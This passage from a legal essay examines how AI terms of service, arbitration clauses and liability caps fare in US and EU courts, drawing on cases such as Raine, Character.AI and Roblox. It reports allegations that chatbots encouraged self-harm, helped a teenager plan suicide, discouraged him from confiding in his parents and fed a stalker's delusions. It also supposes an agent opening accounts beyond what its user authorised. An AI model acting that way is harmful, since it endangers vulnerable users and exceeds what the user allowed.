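The classic browsewrap case is *Specht v. Netscape* (2002). Netscape offered a free program through a "Download" button, and users had to scroll past the button to see any mention of the licence. A federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce the licence's arbitration clause. It held that a reasonably careful user would not have known about the licence, and that clicking a button does not show agreement to terms the user has no reason to know about.

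*Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) concerned websites that offered rewards such as gift cards to people who entered their details. The sites put a notice about their terms near a large "continue" button, in tiny grey print with links that were hard to recognize. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that the notice was too hard to see and that the page never told users that clicking "continue" would count as agreeing.

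In *Keebaugh v. Warner Bros.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit accepted a notice directly below a mobile game's "Play" button, which told players that tapping the button meant accepting the terms. The Central District of California (2026) explained in a later case that the Ninth Circuit also relied on the players having downloaded an app, because people who do that expect a continuing relationship with the company. Someone who opens a chatbot account is in much the same position, but a person who types one question into a free chatbot without signing up probably has a better argument that the terms don't bind them.

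Small differences can lead to different results even within a single case. SimpliSafe, which sells home alarms, argued that its customers had accepted one set of terms when they bought the hardware and another when they began a trial of its monitoring service. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld part of a lower court's refusal to send the dispute to arbitration and reversed the rest.

These cases have made notices easier to see, but requiring a click adds only about one reader for every 280 shoppers. The Restatement of Consumer Contracts, approved by the American Law Institute in 2022, largely accepts that few consumers will read the terms. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose restatements are influential but not binding. Under the Restatement, a standard term becomes part of the contract if the consumer agreed to the transaction after reasonable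 notice of the term and a reasonable chance to review it, even if she never read it.

The Restatement of Consumer Contracts makes it easy for companies to bind users to standard terms, but relies on courts to refuse to enforce unfair or deceptive ones. More than 20 state attorneys general opposed an earlier draft, partly because they thought it required too little of companies when users agree to terms. The approach is a sensible response to evidence that consumers rarely read terms, but it protects them only if a court reviews those terms.

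### Terms too unfair to enforce

Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a court refuses to enforce a term if the company obtained the user's agreement unfairly and the term is unfairly one-sided. The first element is procedural unconscionability, which courts assess by looking for pressure or surprise. The second is substantive unconscionability. California courts require some of each but use a sliding scale, so they require less evidence of pressure or surprise when the term is very harsh.

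Ana could easily meet the first requirement, at least in part, because California courts find some procedural unconscionability in every take-it-or-leave-it contract. Almost everything people sign online is such a contract, so the result usually depends on the second requirement, for which she would have to show more than a bad bargain. Carewell could reply that a $100 cap is normal for the industry and that it could not offer a cheap app without one.

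A user who challenges terms as unconscionable would also have to identify the specific clauses she thinks are unfair. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, parents objected to the gaming platform's rules on confidentiality, costs and the place of arbitration, among other things, but didn't cite the clauses. The Central District of California declined to make the argument for them and found nothing substantively unconscionable.

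Cost is another obstacle. Suppose Ana lost $3,000 in wages, and challenging the cap would take a lawyer 20 hours at $300 an hour. She would spend $6,000 for a chance of recovering $3,000, unless a statute made Carewell pay her legal fees. A class action could spread that cost over thousands of users, but the terms of about half of all AI tools bar class actions.

Consumers sometimes win. In *Pandolfi v. Aviagames*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a refusal to send players' claims to arbitration because the agreement was unconscionable, according to Carlton Fields' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Order Denying Motion to Compel Arbitration*. The court also found the clause on who should decide the agreement's validity unconscionable.

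### Who hears the objection

A delegation clause gives the arbitrator the power to decide whether the arbitration agreement itself is valid and which disputes it covers. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts generally have to enforce such a clause. The US Supreme Court held in *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010) that a court can consider an objection only if it targets the delegation clause specifically. An attack on the contract as a whole goes to the arbitrator. For Ana, the process would be:

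1. A court decides whether she and Carewell formed a contract.
2. If the contract has a delegation clause, the court considers only objections to that clause.
3. If the clause survives, an arbitrator decides whether the arbitration agreement is valid and covers her claim.
4. If it does, the arbitrator also decides the claim, including whether the $100 cap is enforceable.

A judge might therefore never look at the cap. This weakens the bargain in the Restatement, because the company that wrote the unfair term can also choose who reviews it. An arbitrator may still treat Ana fairly, and perhaps resolve her claim faster and more cheaply than a court would. But arbitration is usually private, so other families and regulators may learn nothing about how the app got a dose wrong.

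Roblox's 2023 terms let courts decide whether the arbitration agreement was enforceable, but its 2025 terms gave the arbitrator "exclusive authority" to decide this. The parents in *Garcia* accepted the 2025 terms by opening new accounts in March 2025. The Central District of California decided whether the older claims belonged in arbitration, but left that question to the arbitrator for disputes that arose after the change.

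The wording of an objection can matter just as much. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, a girl's lawyers told the maker of the mobile game Coin Master that she was cancelling "all contracts" with it. A federal judge ruled in December 2025 that this was a challenge to the terms as a whole, which only the arbitrator could hear. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork) explains that the judge distinguished an earlier state case in which the child had cancelled "any" contract. That difference in wording seems a poor reason to deny a child access to a judge.

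### When the user is a child

Minors can make contracts, but they can also disaffirm them, or cancel them because of their age. In California, a minor can do this through any act or statement that shows the intention, and filing a lawsuit can be enough. The rule protects children from their own poor judgement, and it matters for AI services because OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13. However, a minor can't keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations, and courts increasingly ask what the parents agreed to.

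*Garcia* shows both limits. A couple and their daughter, R.G., accused Roblox of improperly collecting data. The parents said in their complaint that they had downloaded the app, supervised R.G. and helped her set up an account. The sign-up page had a clear notice about the terms, "including the arbitration clause", directly under the button. In February 2026 the Central District of California sent the case to arbitration. It held that the parents were parties to the agreement and that their relationship with R.G. made it fair to hold her to it too. It also rejected her attempt to disaffirm the agreement, because she had kept using Roblox until September 2025, months after suing.

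Roblox had lost seven months earlier, in the Southern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel Plaintiff Damien Uhl* (2025). Uhl sued after discovering that an adult posing as a girl had sent his daughter inappropriate messages. Her account showed more than 160 purchases of Robux, the platform's currency, and Roblox argued that each one meant accepting its terms. It lost because it had the burden of proof and could not show that Uhl had made any of those purchases himself. He remembered buying only gift cards, and he had never redeemed one. His daughter had permission for small purchases in Apple's app store, but he said this did not cover Robux.

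The court's second reason was that Roblox had waived its right to arbitrate by first asking the court to dismiss the case on its merits. A divided Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision on this ground in September 2026, according to Sandy (2026) in *"Play Now, Arbitrate Later"—"Not So Fast," Ninth Circuit Says*. Sandy, who advises companies, suggests they add a clause letting the arbitrator decide questions of waiver as well.

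The Roku decision is closer to *Garcia*. Six children sued Roku, which makes streaming devices, alleging that it had collected their voice recordings, locations and browsing histories. In May 2026 the federal court for the Northern District of California held them to an arbitration clause that their parents had accepted, although the children had signed nothing (National Law Review, 2026).

The main difference between these cases is whether the company could show that a parent had accepted the terms. In *Garcia* and the Roku case it could, and the courts extended the parents' agreement to the children. Roblox could not show that Uhl, who was also suing on his own behalf, had accepted its terms, so the court did not have to decide whether a parent's click binds a child.

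The parties can dispute even who has to prove that a user agreed to the terms. Three mothers and their children sued IXL Learning, whose software was part of the children's school curriculum, over its use of their data. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) sent parts of the case back to the lower court, which had "misallocated the burden of proof on mutual assent", according to Berg (2026), in *Parents Must Prove They Can't Refuse Arbitration, 9th Circ. Says*.

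These results have an odd effect: the more a parent supervises, the more evidence the company has that the parent agreed. According to his complaint, Uhl read Roblox's 2017 terms and its guide for parents before he let his children play, but reading them did not commit him to arbitration. The Garcias were committed because they helped a child sign up, whether or not they had read anything. The Central District of California reasonably worried that people could avoid arbitration by having somebody else create their accounts. But a court could address that worry by holding parents to the agreement for their own claims and letting the child disaffirm.

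The same reasoning could even apply to Leo. He never used Carewell's app, which distinguishes him from R.G. and probably from the children in the Roku case. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, write that terms can at most bind people who deal with the AI company. But Carewell could argue that Ana used the app for Leo's benefit, as the Garcias did for their daughter. Leo has the better case, but a weaker one than a stranger would have.

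### The Character.AI dispute

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In December 2024 two mothers sued the company, its founders and Google in Texas. One of them, known in court as A.F., alleged that the chatbots had encouraged her teenage son, J.F., to harm himself and had exposed him to sexual content. The other sued on behalf of an 11-year-old girl, B.R.

Character.AI asked the court in March 2025 to send both children's claims to arbitration. A.F. attached the company's motion to her statement to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025). Character.AI argued that J.F. had accepted its terms in July 2023 by ticking a box, and that B.R. had accepted them in August 2024 by clicking a button with a notice beside it. The terms let the arbitrator decide "all issues", so an arbitrator would also have to decide whether the children were too young to be bound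 by the terms. Federal appeals courts in two other regions had already treated youth as a defence for the arbitrator to consider, not as a reason to doubt that a contract existed.

The company also argued that, even if the judge considered the children's age, they could not disaffirm because they wanted to keep using the service. It cited the mothers' own complaint, which alleged that J.F. would return to Character.AI "the first chance he gets". The company added that it made no difference whether the children were addicted.

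This argument takes the rule about keeping benefits too far. The rule makes sense for a teenager who wants a refund for a bicycle he is still riding. But the mothers alleged that the product harmed children who could not stop using it. If they were right, a child's wish to return was part of the injury and is a poor reason to hold the child to the contract.

The parents replied that a clause "buried" in the terms could not be enforced against children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). They still agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether it was enforceable, but complained that the defendants had left them no practical choice. A.F. told the senators that Character.AI had threatened years of appeals if the family refused. Such delay is legally possible because a company that loses a request for arbitration can appeal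 immediately, and the trial court must pause the case until the appeal ends. A.F. also said that the company refused to take part once the family started arbitration.

A.F. testified that the contract capped Character.AI's liability at $100. The company has reportedly denied offering her that sum or asserting that limit in her case. The denial is consistent with its motion, which deals only with arbitration and never mentions $100. But the family could not know in advance whether the company would invoke the cap.

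By October 2025 an arbitrator had found that one child's claims fell outside the arbitration provision, and a magistrate judge had let them go ahead in court, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The result was surprising because the clause covered "any and all disputes or claims". It came about seven months after the motion, all spent deciding who should hear the case. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle multiple lawsuits by families, Fortune (2026) reported. That agreement makes a court ruling on the cap less likely.

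### When an AI agent clicks "I agree"

The closest authority on AI agents predates them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no person reviewed what they did or the terms they accepted. A federal statute from 2000 adds the condition that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

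Whether a click is attributed to the user probably depends on what the user authorised. Courts already ask this when one person clicks for another. In a Ninth Circuit case about the website company PeopleConnect, the question was whether a lawyer who accepted the site's terms did so on behalf of his client. Jenner & Block's *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Client PeopleConnect*, an account from the winning law firm, describes the decision as confirming that ordinary agency law applies to online terms. Similarly, Uhl's daughter had permission to make small purchases, but this did not amount to permission to buy Robux.

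If Ana tells an agent to book a hotel room for less than $200, she has probably authorised it to accept the hotel's ordinary terms, since nobody can book without them. But if she only asks it to compare prices and it opens accounts on six travel sites, each with an arbitration clause, she has a good argument that she never authorised those agreements. Her AI provider's terms may make her responsible for everything the agent does, but that is a promise to the provider, and the travel sites cannot automatically rely on it.

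Agents also complicate the rules about notice. A program that reads the page's text directly can read tiny grey print as easily as any other text, and it can process 12,000 words of terms in seconds. The law usually treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the person who hired him. If courts extended this rule to software, they might treat Ana as knowing every clause, which could leave her worse off than if she had clicked the button herself. A provider could reduce this risk by making its agent stop before accepting any term that gives up a right to sue, show her the clause and ask whether to continue.

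## Can terms excuse a provider when someone is hurt?

A user who has accepted a provider's terms can still sue over an injury, but a court may find that the terms defeat her claim. In the United States, terms seldom defeat a claim that a defective product injured someone, though they sometimes defeat a claim that a company was careless. Courts haven't settled which rules apply to chatbots. EU law is stricter, and for products first marketed after 8 December 2026, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to a person injured by a defect. In both places, terms can still matter as evidence of what the user knew and did.

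### What OpenAI argued in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, helped him write a note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's own systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content, but the conversations continued.

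The parents are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly and failed to warn people about its dangers. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

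OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, arguing mainly about causation. According to the insurance trade outlet Carrier Management, the company said that Adam had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

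OpenAI also relied on its terms. It blamed the harm at least partly on Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). It pointed out that users under 18 need a parent's permission and that nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also cited its "Limitation of liability" clause, under which people use the service at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

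The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

No jury has heard either account. In February 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge could take over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by late July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The proceeding was still pending in mid-October, when lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join it (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court appears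 to have ruled by then on the defence based on OpenAI's terms.

When someone is hurt, a provider can use its terms as a waiver, as a warning or as evidence of misuse. A waiver means the user gave up the right to sue. A warning means she knew about the danger, and misuse means her own behaviour helped cause the harm. A clause that fails as a waiver may still help the provider as evidence.

### Giving up the right to sue

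The "sole risk" clause is the closest thing to a waiver in OpenAI's answer. American courts have distrusted such clauses in injury cases since *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, something went wrong with the steering and the car hit a wall, injuring her. The fine print on the purchase form limited the warranty to replacing defective parts and excluded every other promise.

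New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the exclusion. Claus could not have found a better warranty elsewhere, because the major American carmakers all used the same one, written by their trade association. The court also let Helen sue, although she had signed nothing. AI users are in a similar position to Claus, since the terms of nearly all AI tools exclude or limit warranties.

Courts soon went further and developed strict product liability, which makes a seller liable for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. This liability doesn't come from the contract, so courts generally don't let a contract remove it. The American Law Institute stated in its 1998 restatement of product liability law that disclaimers and waivers neither bar nor reduce a valid claim for personal injury from a new product.

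Under section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, a seller may exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable. For consumer goods, limiting damages for personal injury is "prima facie unconscionable", so a court presumes that the limit is unfair. Limits on commercial losses carry no such presumption. If Ana had taken the wrong dose herself and the code applied, Carewell would have to justify applying its $100 cap to her hospital bill. But the code might not apply, because a court might decide that an online chatbot is a service.

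A company can more easily exclude liability for negligence. The leading California case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). To be admitted to a university hospital, Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release giving up any claim for negligence by its staff. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release and listed six features of contracts in which such a clause is invalid. The right-hand column gives an estimate of how they would apply to a chatbot that answers health questions.

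| Feature of the contract | Tunkl's hospital | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes | Probably |
| The service is very important to the public, and some people need it | Yes | Arguable |
| The company serves any member of the public who meets its conditions | Yes | Yes |
| The company has much more bargaining power | Yes | Yes |
| The standard contract gives no option to pay more for protection against negligence | Yes | Usually |
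| The customer is under the company's control and exposed to its carelessness | Yes | Partly |

A court can refuse to enforce a release even if the contract lacks some of the six features. But California courts have enforced many releases for activities such as skiing and scuba diving, mainly because those activities aren't essential. A provider would argue that its chatbot isn't essential either. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that writes birthday poems, but much less so for one whose maker promotes it as a place to ask about health.

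Even if the *Tunkl* test allows a release, the release has to be clear. "At your sole risk" doesn't mention negligence, and a user could reasonably take it to mean that she bears only the ordinary risks of a service that is working properly. California courts also won't enforce a release of claims for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or deliberate harm. A minor may also be able to disaffirm the whole contract.

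Adam's parents are suing on their own behalf and as his successors, according to the caption of Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. A waiver that Adam accepted would matter most for the claims they inherited from him. It could also defeat their own wrongful-death claim, because California courts have held that a valid release by the person who died can bar relatives' claims. But OpenAI would first have to show that the release was valid, and a general clause about risk in a 16-year-old's chatbot contract is unlikely to qualify.

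### Is a chatbot a product?

The rule against disclaimers helps injured people most if a chatbot counts as a product, because they could then claim without proving that the provider was careless. However, claims over a bad design or a missing warning often differ little from negligence claims. Juries can also award punitive damages against a company that knew about a danger and failed to warn of it (George Mason University slides, 2026).

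Product liability traditionally covers tangible products but not services, and California courts are still deciding how far it extends to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar question about a book in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after two people relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product.

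A chatbot that gives the wrong dose resembles both the encyclopedia and the faulty software. A federal court in Florida addressed this problem in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. She let most of the claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

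This distinction is useful but hard to apply, because almost any dangerous answer can be presented as either a design choice or a sentence. Leo's lawyers would sue over Heron's design, which failed to check doses against a drug database, and Heron would reply that the sentence "give him two spoonfuls" caused the overdose. The decision is also only a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and an appeal court is unlikely to review it because the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle the case.

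Plaintiffs can lose even when the law treats a system as a product. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a platform's design was addictive, because New York product liability law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Product status isn't always necessary either, since in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, but until Congress or the higher courts settle the question, providers will probably keep arguing that they supply a service.

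### When a clause serves as a warning

A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it warned users about a danger. Providers include many warnings in their terms, but a warning has to reach people in time to affect what they do, and hardly anyone opens the terms.

The warning also has to describe the danger that led to the harm. OpenAI's clause against relying on output as the only source of truth concerns factual errors. The Raines mainly allege that ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal teenager and gave him information that was accurate enough for him to hurt himself. Advice to check facts with another source wouldn't have warned Adam or his parents about that.

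A better argument for OpenAI is that ChatGPT directed Adam to get help at least 100 times, in messages that appeared during the conversations and addressed the actual danger. But the family alleges that it also often failed to offer crisis resources and sometimes discouraged him from confiding in his parents. If a jury believes this, the warnings will look much weaker because ChatGPT contradicted them.

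Good warnings don't necessarily excuse a bad design either. If Heron could prevent most dosing errors for 2 cents a question, telling parents to check the bottle is not an adequate substitute. Parents ask about doses when a child is ill, often at night, and some will miss the warning however prominent it is.

A provider could argue that better wording in its terms would have made no difference to a user who never opened them. It could cite *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which a mother gave her baby aspirin without reading the label, which was in English, or asking anyone to translate it. California's Supreme Court held that she could not blame the baby's injury on inaccuracies in a label she had never read. The user's best answer is that the provider put the warning in the wrong place.

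### Misuse that the provider expected

OpenAI's terms probably help it most as evidence of misuse. A manufacturer doesn't have to pay for everything people do with its product, and a person who breaks a clear rule may deserve part of the blame.

The five kinds of use in OpenAI's answer are not interchangeable, however. Whether a use is "unauthorised" depends on the contract OpenAI wrote, but it is "unforeseeable" only if a reasonable company would not have expected it. A chair maker can foresee that people will stand on its chairs, even if it prints "for sitting only" underneath. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

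A ban in the usage policy can therefore work against the provider. OpenAI prohibited people from using ChatGPT for self-harm because it expected some would try. It had also built systems to detect such messages, which flagged 377 of Adam's. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate came after Adam's death, so the court will need to consider what OpenAI knew earlier. Still, it's hard to see how the company could call this kind of use unforeseeable.

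The age rule has a similar weakness. It gives little indication of whether a 16-year-old can recognise that a chatbot is making him worse, and it shows that OpenAI expected teenagers to use the service. ChatGPT's answers might have been just as dangerous if Adam's parents had given permission. The rule would help OpenAI more if the company had checked for permission and Adam had deceived it.

Even foreseeable misuse can reduce what the provider pays. Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility into percentages. If it values a loss at $1 million and finds the user 30% responsible, the provider might owe $700,000. Comparative fault is a much better way to use the terms than a waiver or a $100 cap, because the jury can consider whether the user knew the rule, understood the danger and could have acted differently. California judges a child's conduct by what a reasonably careful child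 of the same age, intelligence and experience would do, and most careful 16-year-olds don't read terms of service.

A person in a suicidal crisis has less control over their behaviour than someone who deliberately asks a chatbot for help with a fraud. A term that is good evidence against the fraudster could therefore be poor evidence against Adam.

OpenAI's most serious defences don't depend on its terms. American courts have often, with exceptions, treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that a church's pastoral counsellors had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. OpenAI could argue that it owed Adam no greater duty. The family could reply that OpenAI, unlike the church, designed a product, distributed it to hundreds of millions of people and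 monitored their conversations automatically.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Heron's model outputs a made-up dose, Heron can't escape liability by pointing out that no employee chose the number. But the law still allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so providers can still use their terms as evidence of misuse.

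### The EU's rule against contractual limits

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several of these questions by statute. It defines software as a product and covers products that companies supply free of charge, so a company can be liable for a free chatbot. Member states must write the rules into national law, and the rules apply to products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Courts may have to decide when an update turns an older chatbot into a new product.

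Article 15, the most important provision for terms of service, prevents a manufacturer from limiting or excluding by contract its liability to an injured person under the directive. A $100 cap would therefore have no effect on a claim that the directive covers, even if the provider displayed the cap clearly and the user read it carefully.

Article 7 still leaves some room for warnings. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider its presentation and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release. A prominent warning could affect what safety people may expect, but banning a common and obvious use wouldn't make that use unforeseeable.

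The directive covers only certain losses. The table assumes that a defect in an AI product caused the loss.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A child needs hospital treatment after a wrong dose | Yes |
| A user develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a firm's customer records | No |
| A household robot breaks a laptop that its owner uses for both work and leisure | Yes |
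| An agent books the wrong flight | No |
| A chatbot's tax advice leads to a fine | No |

The limits of the directive's coverage can be odd. Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, point out that it covers damage to a laptop used for both work and personal purposes, but not the loss of data used for both. They also expect uncertainty about what medical evidence courts will require for psychological harm.

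The missed flight and the fine are pure financial losses, involving no injury or damage. The directive leaves these to contract law and other national rules, so a liability cap may still apply to them unless the Unfair Contract Terms Directive or another law forbids it. Most everyday mistakes by AI agents will probably cost people money rather than injure them, so terms of service will remain important in Europe.

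Under Article 13, a court may reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage. If a court values Leo's injury at €50,000 and finds that Ana's failure to read the label contributed 20%, then on a plain reading Leo can still claim the full €50,000, because Ana is a third party to his claim. If Ana had taken the overdose herself, the court could reduce her award to €40,000.

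California law protects injured people less in negligence cases, where each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Leo would have to recover the rest of those damages from his mother, which would be of little use to a four-year-old. The EU rule protects him better, although national law may let the companies seek a contribution from Ana afterwards.

Leo could claim against both companies. Carewell made the app, and Heron's model would probably count as a component of it. If a defect in the model made the app defective, each company could be liable to him for the full amount, and they could then divide that amount between themselves.

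He would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused his injury, which is difficult when the evidence is on Heron's servers. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective, though the company can rebut this. The court can make a similar presumption when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules help families like Ana's more than any rewording of the terms could, because they give an injured person access to what the provider knows.

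Providers will have other defences. A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Providers may also argue that a wrong answer is information, not a software defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a bad health tip did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The preamble to the new directive also excludes information from its definition of a product.

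That argument should be weaker for a chatbot. The newspaper printed a columnist's mistake, but Heron's software produces the answer itself, so an error may show that the software doesn't work safely. Still, courts could read the exclusion broadly, and then Article 15 wouldn't help people who followed dangerous advice.

### People who never accepted the terms

A provider can't use a waiver against someone who never agreed to it. In April 2025 a gunman killed a man at Florida State University, and the man's widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment's free speech protections do not protect the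 company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. One exception is a therapist's duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens, which California's Supreme Court recognised in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Florida courts have been more reluctant to impose that duty, but they do recognise a general duty on anyone whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. The widow therefore has a stronger case if she can show that ChatGPT actively helped with the attack, rather than only that OpenAI failed to report it.

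Much depends on how specifically OpenAI had to foresee the danger. It probably couldn't have predicted an attack at that university on that day without examining the gunman's conversations. But any large provider can foresee that some users will ask for help with violence, which is why usage policies forbid such requests. Providers would have little reason to look for warning signs if they were liable only when they knew of the exact attack, but holding them liable for every crime a user discussed could lead them to report thousands of harmless people to the police.

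The gunman was plainly to blame, and his breach of the terms may help OpenAI argue that. But the breach does nothing to compensate the widow, and an indemnity from him would probably be worthless even if OpenAI had one.

Two lawsuits over another killing may show how much the terms matter. A ChatGPT user killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's suit is among the cases grouped with *Raine*, and his estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI could try to use its terms against the son's estate, but the mother's claim doesn't depend on anything he agreed to. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the son's case, finding that the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

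Users' waivers do not bind state governments either. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. If the states prove that OpenAI misled the public, a disclaimer in its terms will be a weak defense, because very few of the people who saw the safety claims would have read it.

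Outsiders may also want protection before anyone gets hurt. That same April a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions about her. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). She had to ask a court because OpenAI's terms allowed the company to suspend him but gave her no right to insist on it.

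## Which AI terms does EU unfair-terms law forbid?

EU law probably stops AI providers from enforcing several of their usual clauses against consumers, such as caps on liability for injuries, blanket "as is" disclaimers and an unlimited power to change the service. As of early December 2026, no EU court appears to have ruled on an AI provider's terms under these rules, so the best evidence is the law itself and court rulings on banks, gas suppliers and social networks.

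The main rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993). A term that is unfair under this Directive doesn't bind the consumer, even if she read it and ticked a box beside it. American courts spend much of their effort on whether the user agreed. Agreement matters much less in the EU because the law assumes that consumers have too little knowledge and bargaining power to influence the terms, according to *Unfair Terms* (2023), a fact sheet from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

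### How a court applies the Directive

A court has to work through five points:

1. **A consumer contract.** One side must be a business and the other a person acting outside their trade or profession. Ana qualifies when she asks about Leo's medicine, but a translator who uses a chatbot for paid work does not.
2. **No individual negotiation.** The company must have drafted the term in advance, so that the consumer could not influence it. A company that says it negotiated a standard term has to prove it.
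3. **No exemption.** Courts cannot review how the contract defines its main subject matter, or whether the price is too high, as long as those terms are in plain, intelligible language. Terms that reflect mandatory law are also exempt.
4. **Unfairness.** Under Article 3(1), a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and creates a "significant imbalance" between the two sides' rights and duties that harms the consumer. The court considers the type of service, the other terms and the circumstances when the parties made the contract.
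5. **The consequence.** The consumer is free of the unfair term, and the rest of the contract continues if it can work without it.

The Directive doesn't require the consumer to pay, so it can cover a free chatbot. The company doesn't have to seek a profit either. In July 2026 the Court of Justice held that a Slovak public body offering cheap housing loans counted as a seller or supplier, according to NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026). In October it allowed courts to review restrictions that a Polish investment fund had placed in its articles of association. So courts would probably also review a harsh rule that an AI provider moved from its main terms to a usage policy.

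Written terms must be in plain, intelligible language, and if the meaning is in doubt, the reading that favours the consumer applies. This rule on interpretation doesn't apply when a consumer association asks a court to ban a clause. Otherwise a company could defend an ambiguous clause with a mild reading that its customers had never heard.

The Directive sets a minimum level of consumer protection, which EU countries may exceed. In Britain, Part 2 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 implements the Directive for newer contracts, as Henderson Chambers' *European Commission Guidance* (2019) explains.

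### What would the consumer have accepted?

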